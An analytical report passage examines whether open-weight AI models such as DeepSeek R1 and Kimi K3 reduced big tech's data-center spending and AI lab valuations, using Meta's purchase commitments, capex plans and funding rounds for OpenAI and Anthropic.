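Commitments reveal a decision earlier than capex does, because companies disclose large contracts in filings before suppliers deliver. At the end of October 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had commitments totaling more than $3 trillion, according to an Arabic version of the story, الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not yet begun and $1.9 trillion for other purchases.

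The filings agree with Bloomberg on the two largest buyers.

| 30 September 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 924 | 455 | 254 |
| Leases not yet begun | 131 | 356 | 165 |
| Total | 1,055 | 810 | 419 |

The totals are hard to compare. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the maximum in its long-term contracts, while Meta and Amazon count the minimum. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, but Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. Some of the money has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's payments for films and other content, or Meta's for consumer devices. Some of it is for years far in the future, since Alphabet's energy contracts run until 2054. "$3 trillion" can also refer to different sets of companies. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley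 count that reaches about the same total, but it covers the same five companies plus the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom.

One company's figures over time avoid most of these problems. The next table gives Meta's purchase commitments, without leases.

| End of | Commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 32.1 |
| March 2025 | 30.1 |
| June 2025 | 28.0 |
| September 2025 | 81.2 |
| March 2026 | 237.7 |
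| June 2026 | 349.3 |
| September 2026 | 454.5 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments*, on a site that copies data from company filings. The site's figure for March 2026 matches the one in Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), which is some evidence that its other figures are accurate. The figure for June 2026 comes from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*.

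Meta did not rush to sign long contracts after R1. Its commitments fell slightly over the next five months, then nearly tripled over the summer of 2025. Commitments shrink whenever a supplier delivers, so the fall doesn't mean that Meta canceled anything. But if R1 had led Meta to reserve much more equipment at once, the June 2025 figure should have been higher. Meta may have reacted to R1 more slowly, but by the summer it also had other reasons to order more.

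Kimi K3 came out two weeks into the third quarter of 2026. Meta's commitments grew by $112 billion in the second quarter and by $105 billion in the third. In July, Meta also signed about $68 billion of data center leases, due to start in 2027 and 2028. These commitments are better evidence than the capex forecasts for 2026, and they don't support the claim that open models quickly deter investment. But the evidence covers only one company and one quarter, and Meta may have negotiated many of the contracts before July.

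Existing contracts also keep companies from cutting spending quickly. Meta has to pay $121 billion under its contracts in 2027, compared with planned capital spending of $135–145 billion for 2026. Part of the $121 billion is for rented cloud computing, which does not count as capex, but Meta would find it hard to save much in 2027 even if a free model as good as any of its own appeared in January. Amazon has more freedom, with about $64 billion due that year for property and equipment. Companies could renegotiate, as Axios points out, but high spending in the year after a model release may still reflect contracts that managers would no longer sign.

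### Why a comparison can't isolate the effect

An event study measures a sudden change in prices, and construction budgets don't change suddenly. For slower outcomes, economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. They find one group that an event affected and another that it did not, and calculate

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group).

Spending growth at similar unaffected companies is an estimate of how much spending at the affected companies would have grown without the event. If spending grew by $20 billion at each affected company and by $30 billion at each unaffected one, the event probably reduced spending by $10 billion at each affected company.

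R1 left no unaffected group of similar companies to compare the large builders with. Every large builder could download it on the same day and knew that its customers and rivals could too. Smaller cloud companies sell to the same customers, so R1 could have affected them as well. Chinese companies had the same model and also had a domestic success to celebrate. A supermarket chain was barely affected, but its spending is a poor guide to how fast cloud companies would have grown without R1. If R1 had cut every builder's plans by $10 billion, comparing any two of them would have shown no effect.

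A researcher could instead compare companies that R1 affected to different degrees, such as one that sells access to models and one that rents out computing, but the difference between them would not show how R1 changed total spending. Suppose the model seller's spending grows by $6 billion less than the other company's. R1 may have cut the model seller's budget by $6 billion, raised the other company's by $6 billion, or cut the two budgets by $16 billion and $10 billion respectively. Total spending would fall by $6 billion in the first case, rise by $6 billion in the second and fall by $26 billion in the third.

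The remaining option is to compare each company with its own past but, as with share prices, other events happened close to the model releases. OpenAI announced Stargate the day after R1, the large cloud companies published their plans within three weeks, and Kimi K3 came out shortly before another round of results. By August 2026 there was also a new moratorium on data center approvals in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Quarterly figures combine the effects of all these events.

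Long construction times make R1's effect harder to isolate. If R1 changed spending gradually over three years, its effect overlaps with the effects of Llama 4, Kimi K3 and every closed model released in between. Companies may also have allowed for a strong open model in their earlier plans. If so, even a perfect measurement of the change in January 2025 would capture only the part of R1's effect that they had not planned for.

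### Data that would allow a better test

Companies' decisions to build data centers leave dated records long before they affect quarterly spending. For example, a researcher could use permit applications for power plants to add up the megawatts that builders applied for in each month of 2024 and 2025. The study would still lack an unaffected group for comparison, but a sharp change in February 2025 would be much more persuasive than a gradual rise over the next two years. Dated orders for turbines, transformers and chips would also work, but suppliers seldom publish them.

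Canceled options would help test the deterrence argument only if the reasons were known, because a count alone would treat different decisions alike. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, but it moved the capacity to other sites, and Microsoft took over the 900 MW next door. In June Crusoe paused work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at the request of a customer it did not name, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Both decisions came before Kimi K3.

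Internal budgets would be the best source, if companies ever released them. They could show any change in total spending, how much computing was for stronger models and how much for customers, and which competitor the managers had in mind.

The extra amount builders pay for speed is better evidence of racing than the size of their budgets, and contracts would show it. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips, compared with $9–11 billion for an ordinary data center without chips. Not all of the difference is a premium for speed, because data centers on the grid also pay for power plants through their electricity bills. But Cleanview reports that Stargate's builders chose their own power plants because they thought the grid was too slow, and Crusoe had applied for its permit five months before R1's release.

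The hurry did not put OpenAI ahead. Amazon's grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. In a memo to staff that year, the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser argued that the company's early investment in computing gave it an advantage over Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

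## Meta: releasing Llama while raising spending

Of the four large cloud companies, only Meta gave away its best AI models while spending on the same scale as companies that sell theirs. It has since changed its release policy twice, keeping its new main model closed in April 2026 and then publishing an open version of a successor in October. Its budget kept growing throughout.

### Why Meta gave Llama away

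Advertising brought in $46.8 billion of Meta's $48.4 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Meta earns almost nothing from selling models, so it loses little by publishing them, and a rival's free model takes little revenue from it. The deterrence argument, in which open models reduce what a lab can charge, therefore barely applies to Meta.

Apart from Llama, Meta earns money from AI systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said better recommendations had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6% that year. These systems can use the same chips as Llama. A lasting 5% rise in advertising revenue would have been worth about $2 billion a quarter at the time, so Meta had a reason to buy AI chips whether or not it charged for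 Llama.

Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta had built its apps for Apple's phones under Apple's rules, and he called that experience a "major reason" for supporting open AI (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*). If a few competitors controlled the best models, they could constrain Meta in the same way.

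Zuckerberg also expected that releasing Llama would save Meta money. In January 2025 he compared Llama to Open Compute, Meta's program for sharing its data center designs. Other companies already had similar systems, so Meta would have gained little by keeping the designs secret, and prices fell once suppliers standardized on them. He thought chip makers would likewise adapt their products to Llama and make it cheaper to run.

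Skeptics argued that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up a field that others led, according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024). Zuckerberg's comparison partly supports their view, because it implies that a company should share technology when it is behind and keep it secret when it is ahead.

A free rival model could still weaken Meta's reasons for training its own, since Meta could use DeepSeek's models in its apps instead. Avoiding dependence on DeepSeek is a weak reason for Meta to train its own model, because nobody can withdraw weights that Meta has already downloaded. After R1, Zuckerberg added a national reason, saying he expected one open standard to prevail worldwide and wanted it to be American.

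### The January 2025 plan

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1 and three days before the sell-off, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would invest $60–65 billion that year. Analysts had expected $51.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* (2025). The midpoint of Meta's plan was 59% above the $39.2 billion it spent in 2024, while the analysts' figure was 31% above it.

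Commentators have cited this plan both as a response to DeepSeek and as proof that Meta had decided before the shock. RICentral's *Microsoft and Meta's AI Investment Plans Are Full Steam Ahead* (2025) does both, covering the plan in a discussion of how big companies would respond to DeepSeek but dating the announcement to a few days before the market fell.

The dates show that Meta's spending increase was not a response to the sell-off, but it could have been a response to R1 or the earlier V3. However, Meta was already drawing up its 2025 budget in October 2024. Zuckerberg said then that the company had not settled on a final figure, and Meta's chief financial officer told investors to expect "significant" growth in capital spending. DeepSeek could at most have added to an increase that Meta already expected.

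The timing of the announcement may owe more to Stargate. Companies normally publish spending plans with their results, but Zuckerberg posted Meta's on Facebook five days before its results and three days after OpenAI and its partners presented theirs at the White House. He may have wanted to compete for attention, and may not have changed the budget.

Meta's decision on 29 January to keep the plan is more informative, because by then its managers had seen both R1 and the market's reaction. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early" to judge what DeepSeek meant for capital spending. He argued that pretraining might take a smaller share of computing in future, but that reasoning models needed more inference and Meta had billions of people to serve. He admitted that Meta might later find it needed less infrastructure. An analyst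 quoted by Fortune (2025) thought DeepSeek might already have made the spending look "bloated, not visionary".

Zuckerberg came closer to describing a race when he talked about AI engineers. He expected that in 2025 it would become possible to build an AI agent that could program as well as a mid-level engineer. He said whichever company built it first would gain "a meaningful advantage" in advancing its own AI research, which is a reason to hurry before a rival does it. He was already worried about falling behind before DeepSeek was well known. In July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1, he told Bloomberg that companies might be building too much, but that being behind could leave them out of position for 10 to 15 years.

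Yet Meta's chief financial officer said that most of the 2025 capital spending would go to the core business, meaning the apps and their advertising. At the midpoint of the planned range, that leaves less than about $31 billion for generative AI. She warned that the split was hard to measure, because Meta could move servers bought for one purpose to the other. This also made the purchases less risky, since Meta could still use chips bought for a disappointing Llama model to rank advertisements.

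### Llama 4 and the superintelligence lab

Zuckerberg had wanted Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, and he wanted Llama 4 to lead. After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, critics accused the company of training it on test questions, which would have inflated its scores. A former Meta AI executive denied this that month (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the Llama family got a middling reception from users and in independent rankings.

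A shortage of chips doesn't obviously explain the disappointment. Meta trained the Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100 chips, about six times as many as it had used for Llama 3.1. Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that the cluster was bigger than anything he had seen reported elsewhere.

Meta then spent heavily on people. In June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). It also offered engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports. The stake alone cost nearly a quarter as much as Meta's planned capital spending for the year. This spending was probably Meta's clearest attempt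 to catch up, but capex figures leave it out because they don't count salaries or shares in other companies.

Meta also ordered more equipment and capacity, but its purchase commitments did not jump until the summer of 2025. That timing fits a response to Llama 4's poor reception better than a response to R1. But contracts of this size take months to negotiate, so Meta may have started some of the talks before it set up the new lab.

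On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was "now in sight". He expected the technology's path to be set during the rest of the decade. He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because such systems would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. If Meta hoped to take the lead, it would also have had a commercial reason to be careful, and we can't tell from the letter whether that or safety mattered more.

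### Closed Muse models and the return to open weights

In January 2026 Meta told investors it would spend $115–135 billion that year, about twice its plan for 2025. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described the company as racing to catch up after falling behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all generally keep their best models closed.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April without publishing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Meta offered selected partners a preview through its own servers, and Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led on some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but was weaker at programming and long unsupervised tasks. An updated version in July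 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on a programming leaderboard. Based on the Open Compute comparison, one would have expected another open release, because Meta was still behind.

Meta began to reverse course on 10 August, less than four weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It released a family of small open-weight models, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the release. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot and opposed restricting access to foreign ones.

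Meta may have had other motives. Nolan suggests it wanted to regain momentum after releasing weaker models and to win political support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points to customers' rising inference costs and their desire for more control over the models they used. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* reports that cheap Chinese open models had led American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own.

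On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, at least nine weeks after Muse Spark 1.2 went on sale. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware.

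People who run Muse Spark Open themselves use hardware that Meta doesn't have to buy, but Meta pays for the computing when its consumer agent, Muse, carries out tasks for users. Fitzgerald quotes the company's October description of Muse as "very compute-intensive to run" and its forecast that cost efficiency would improve more than tenfold within a year. If the improvement is tenfold and use grows twentyfold, Muse will still need about twice as much computing. Part of Meta's capital spending therefore depends on how popular the agent becomes, whether or not the company releases its weights.

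### What could explain the spending

The table compares Meta's release policy with its spending plans at the time.

| Date | Recent or planned model | Release policy | Capital spending plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Open weights | $38–40 billion for 2024 |
| January 2025 | Llama 4, in training | Open weights | $60–65 billion for 2025 |
| January 2026 | Muse Spark, in development | Closed | $115–135 billion for 2026 |
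| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | $130–145 billion for 2026 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open version of a closed model | $135–145 billion for 2026 |

Meta planned a 59% increase in spending while it was publishing its best models, which is enough to disprove a general rule that open release prevents a developer from investing heavily. Its planned spending then doubled as it prepared its first closed model. That does not by itself show that closing the models freed Meta to spend more, because the combined plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also roughly doubled between early 2025 and January 2026, and none of those companies had made the same switch.

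There is little evidence that competition from other open models pushed Meta to spend more. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that DeepSeek had strengthened his belief in open release, but he drew no conclusion about capital spending, and Meta's commitments did not jump in the following months. In August 2026 he again gave Chinese competition as a reason to publish models. DeepSeek may have affected spending indirectly, because it gave anyone disappointed by Llama 4 a strong free alternative. Without one, Llama 4 might have seemed good enough, and Meta might not have rebuilt its AI division.

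The timing better supports the idea that Meta spent more because it was falling behind. The hiring and the new contracts followed Llama 4, and the largest increase in the annual plan followed a year in which closed rivals had better models. But this explanation is hard to separate from open competition, because the Chinese developers that Zuckerberg worried about publish their weights. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and sold access at the same low price, Meta would have faced an equally capable rival, but Llama would have kept its position among developers who wanted to run a model themselves. Meta's accounts don't distinguish spending in response to better models from spending in response to free ones.

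Meta could also afford to spend more, whatever its rivals did. In late 2024, 60% of its apps' revenue was operating profit. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so investors who dislike his plans can sell their shares but can't remove him. Meta had also long funded an unprofitable division, Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. It lost $9.4 billion in the second half of 2024 on revenue of about $1.4 billion.

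Advertising income alone doesn't explain the size of the increase, because capital spending grew much faster than revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Share of revenue | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 40.6 | 9.2 | 23% | 15.5 |
| October–December 2024 | 48.4 | 14.8 | 31% | 13.2 |
| July–September 2026 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 54% | Negative |

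Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying for its operations and capital spending. Meta paid in the fourth quarter of 2024 for some servers that had arrived in the third, so the average of the two quarters is a better baseline. From that average, revenue rose by about 45% while capital spending nearly tripled. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the squeeze on cash in the latest quarter to legal settlements as well as AI spending. Even so, Meta was now raising money outside the company as well as investing its spare advertising profits.

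With so few companies, it is difficult to test whether founders' voting control explains the growth in spending. Meta's latest plan for 2026 is about 3.6 times what it spent in 2024. The multiple is 3.8 for Alphabet, a little under 3 for Amazon and 2.2 for Microsoft. Meta and Alphabet both earn most of their revenue from advertising and have founders with special voting shares, so their faster growth fits this explanation. They also started from smaller budgets, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. Alphabet's spending is growing slightly faster than Meta's even though Alphabet keeps its best models closed, so Meta's growth can be explained without reference to its open models.

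Zuckerberg treated Meta's income as a competitive advantage. In January 2025 he told investors that Meta could afford to use more computing for each answer than rivals that lacked "the business model to support it on a sustainable basis". OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable advertising business and had to persuade outside investors to pay for their chips.

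## Private funding of AI labs after DeepSeek-R1

The deterrence argument applies far more directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, than to Meta. If free models had removed the reward for being ahead, investors should have paid less for the leading labs after January 2025. Instead, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. That increase rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which nobody will fund a leading lab once a free model comes close. It is much harder to tell whether the labs would have been worth even more without open competition.

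### Funding rounds, January 2025 to November 2026

A private company raises money by selling new shares in a funding round. Its pre-money valuation is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares before the sale, and

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money.

News reports use both, so one price can appear as two different numbers. The table gives post-money valuations in billions of dollars.

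| Date | Company | New money | Valuation | Type of deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic | 2 | 60 | Under negotiation before R1 |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 | SoftBank investment, nearly final |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 | Private round |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 | Private round |
| February 2026 | xAI | – | 1,250 | Merger with SpaceX |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 30 | 380 | Private round |
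| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 | Private round |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 | Private round |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, including xAI | 86 | 1,770 | Stock-market listing |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | 11 | 1,250 | Private round |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | 119.5 | 1,500 | Listing and private placement |

The September 2025 figures come from Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025), and the figures for SpaceX's listing come from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交S-1计划纳斯达克上市 冲刺美股首家基础大模型上市公司* (2026).

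Reports differ on the size of OpenAI's early 2026 funding round. The blogger Dubach reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion in February, while the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives $122 billion at $852 billion in March. Subtracting the new money from either valuation leaves $730 billion, so OpenAI probably kept the round open and sold another $12 billion of shares at the same price. Dubach also reports that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion with $14 billion of annualized revenue, which matches the figures Anthropic published.

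xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to follow. SpaceX was worth $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after the merger, but some of the extra $450 billion may have come from its rockets and satellites.

### The Anthropic round that straddled the sell-off

On 7 January 2025, 13 days before DeepSeek released R1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Funding at $60 Billion Value* (2025) reported that Anthropic was close to raising $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion, including the new money. *AI startup Anthropic to raise $2 billion at $60 billion valuation* (Tong, Hu and Sriram, 2025) reported the same terms from Reuters' own sources. On 3 March, five weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation.

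The pre-money valuation is $58 billion in both cases, so investors paid the price discussed before R1. They bought 75% more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell.

heise online's *Claude developer Anthropic receives over 3 billion US dollars in funding* attributed this success to an AI boom that DeepSeek had triggered, and pointed out that Anthropic's value had tripled. DeepSeek may have helped to enlarge the round, but it can't explain the tripling, because the terms reported before R1 already included nearly all of it.

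The unchanged price is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic and its main investors may have fixed the $58 billion before R1 and not revisited it. A year later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported talks on a new round, this time with a valuation that excluded the new money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in that round, and its pre-money valuation was again exactly the one in the early report. Anthropic and its main investors seem to settle on a price early and then let demand determine how much Anthropic raises.

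The size of the round is more informative. Investors who thought R1 had damaged Anthropic could have bought less or withdrawn, but investors as a group bought more. However, Anthropic had just launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have attracted buyers who would otherwise have hesitated. The round might also have grown even more without R1. The later round tripled to $30 billion, although part of that was money Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised.

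OpenAI's fundraising supports the same conclusion. By early March, according to VentureBeat, SoftBank was reportedly finalizing its $40 billion investment at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. Without a pre-R1 price for comparison, this is a less useful test, but it shows that a very large investor was still willing to fund a closed lab weeks after Nvidia's record loss.

### Valuations compared with revenue

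Later valuations rose partly because the labs were selling much more. Dividing a lab's valuation by its annual revenue gives a multiple, the amount investors pay for each dollar of sales.

| Date | Company | Valuation ($ billion) | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 61.5 | about 1.4 | 44 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 965 | 47 | 21 |
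| November 2026 | Anthropic | 1,500 | 67 | 22 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | 840 | 20 | 42 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | 1,250 | 40 | 31 |

The revenue figure for March 2025 is a rough estimate based on Anthropic's statement that its annualized revenue had grown more than tenfold in the year to February 2026. The November figures are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion for Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) and $10 billion for OpenAI (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Companies usually calculate annualized revenue from their latest month, which gives a higher figure when sales are growing. On that basis, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November and a multiple of 25.

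Both multiples fell, as the deterrence argument would predict, but multiples also fall when a young company's growth slows. In March 2025 investors paid 44 times Anthropic's revenue, a price that was only about 4 times its revenue a year later. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%. At that pace, it would grow 4.4-fold in a year, and a multiple of 22 would be 5 times the next year's revenue. Few investors would count on that pace continuing, since quarterly growth had just dropped from 144%. Still, slower growth could explain the lower multiple without any effect from open models.

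Valuation multiples can also fail to show damage from open models. If a lab loses a third of its customers to a free model and its valuation also falls by a third, the multiple stays the same.

### Monopoly or a large market

Investors can value an AI lab highly even if they don't expect a single lab to win. If they value labs at 20 times expected annual profit, a lab that sells $100 billion of AI a year and keeps 60% as profit is worth $1.2 trillion, and so is one that sells $400 billion and keeps 15%. The first lab's margin depends on having no close rival, so it would lose most of its value if another lab caught up. The second already faces strong competition in a huge market. Open models could turn the first situation into the second by lowering prices and increasing use, without changing the lab's valuation.

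The reward for leading is the difference in value between a leader and a follower, so the gap between the labs' valuations is more informative than either valuation alone. In February 2026, OpenAI was worth 2.2 times as much as Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's shares were in less demand among investors buying from existing shareholders. By November, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and was worth 20% more. Investors still rewarded the lab that pulled ahead, but Anthropic's lead was in revenue, which does not necessarily mean it had the stronger model.

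Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technical position mattered. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That is close to the definition of racing, but a prospectus is a legal document in which companies list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone doesn't show how much weight managers or investors gave it.

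A lab's ability to keep high margins depends largely on how easily its customers can leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note, argues that open-weight models narrow the gap in test scores but do not replace the connections between Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and its customers' own systems. It expects leads in test scores to fade much faster than switching costs. Dubach thinks switching costs are close to zero, because most providers accept requests in the same format and a programmer can change models by editing two lines of code. He acknowledges that Amazon's cloud business cut its prices 134 times and still reached record margins, but he doubts that a lab selling text through a standard interface can keep customers from leaving in the same way.

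So far customers have mostly stayed. Anthropic reported that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, although cheaper open models were available throughout. This is evidence against a rapid switch to open models, but weaker evidence about margins, since customers can spend more in total while paying less for each task.

Private valuations can also overstate what investors think a company is worth, because late investors often negotiate protection against losses. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for 1% of a lab valued at $100 billion, with the right to get its money back before other shareholders receive anything. If the lab is later sold for $20 billion, the fund collects $1 billion instead of $200 million. The fund might therefore accept the $100 billion valuation even if it thinks ordinary shares are worth much less. Huxiu reports that Anthropic raised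 much of its early money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares and also give the lender some protection.

Some investors have business reasons to pay a high price. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing to OpenAI, promised $80 billion of the $110 billion it raised in February 2026. The public buyers of Anthropic's shares in November had no special protection, and most had nothing to sell to the company, so the price they paid is better evidence of what investors expected.

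### Venture capital after Kimi K3

OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture capital committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. The article called the release of Kimi K3 the "first major crack" in the expectation of easy returns. Pension funds and other institutions that invest in venture funds had put up with years of low payouts, and the venture funds had promised them large stock-market listings. Much of that promise depended on OpenAI and Anthropic, which cheaper open models now threatened.

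The columnist had been wrong before, suggesting in early 2025 that DeepSeek might be an "extinction-level event" for funds that had bet everything on frontier labs. Both labs went on to release much stronger models and multiply their revenue, as the columnist admits.

Some investors had already voiced similar concerns. In June, before Kimi K3, an early Anthropic investor told Axios that customers were noticing how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). In July, another investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The remaining 5% could be valuable if it consists of the hardest and best-paid work.

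OpenAI's next round went badly. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October, OpenAI lowered that target by 11%. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to raise about $30 billion and that some investors reduced their share. By early November, it had raised $11 billion.

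The timing fits the deterrence argument, since this was OpenAI's first funding round after Kimi K3. But the reports attribute the reduced price to doubts about whether spending on data centers would pay off, and shares in AI companies had just fallen sharply. OpenAI's annualized revenue had also stayed flat from September to November, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections. OpenAI may have lost some of those sales to open models and some to Anthropic. Even at the reduced price, OpenAI was worth 47% more than in March.

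Anthropic had the opposite experience. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, six weeks before Kimi K3, and published its prospectus in October. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that the company offered about 19% more shares than planned and still priced them at $83, above its range of $70–78. The $81 billion raised was already a record for a stock-market debut, and later sales brought the total to $119.5 billion.

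Reports that Anthropic had lowered its ambitions should be read with care, because valuations of the same offering differed. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) valued it at $1.4 trillion. At $78 a share, these figures imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares, respectively. The lower count probably leaves out shares that noteholders and employees were entitled to receive.

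The two labs' different results suggest that investors cared more about how each company was doing than about Kimi K3. If K3 had badly damaged the business of selling closed models, both labs should have struggled, though a smaller effect on both is still possible. Anthropic's existing shares gained about 137% between the February and May rounds, but only around 50% between May and the listing. Its revenue growth slowed over the same months, and some investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

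Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December, around the time it joined a stock index. Because the price could rise by a third in one week with no obvious news about open models, a difference of 10% or 20% between two funding rounds is weak evidence that open models affected the valuation.

### Money for labs that publish their models

According to the catch-up argument, open models will bring in new developers, so investment in those developers would be evidence for it. The US figures limit how large that investment could have been. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026. If PitchBook counted all of it, all other US startups, across every industry, raised less than $145 billion combined. The count excludes foreign developers of open models, such as Moonshot and the French company Mistral.

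Some new developers did appear. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model in the same week as Kimi K3. It published the weights and designed the model for customers to adapt. Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family of open models, hoping to sell more chips. Neither company was trying to profit by charging for exclusive access to the best model, so their entry shows that AI development was attracting competitors, but not that more of them were racing for the frontier.

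Investors are concentrating on two closed labs while a well-known newcomer gives its model away. This largely fits the earlier example of a closed lab facing a free rival, in which a newcomer gave up sooner than the established lab. But rising costs would produce the same concentration. If a competitive model requires tens of billions of dollars, few companies can raise enough to build one, whether or not anybody publishes weights.

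## Government, Gulf and Chinese investment in computing

Rising costs are less of an obstacle for governments and state-backed companies. According to the catch-up argument, open models make catching up look feasible. If so, state money should have gone into new competitors after R1's release in January 2025. The Gulf states, the European Union and China all announced large investments after the release. But much of the computing planned in the Gulf will serve American companies that were already competing, and a chip shortage makes it hard to tell how much Chinese companies would like to build.

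| | Under way before R1 | Announced after R1 | Running by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | MGX's investment in the American Stargate project | 5 GW campus, starting with the 1 GW Stargate UAE | Nothing confirmed at Stargate UAE |
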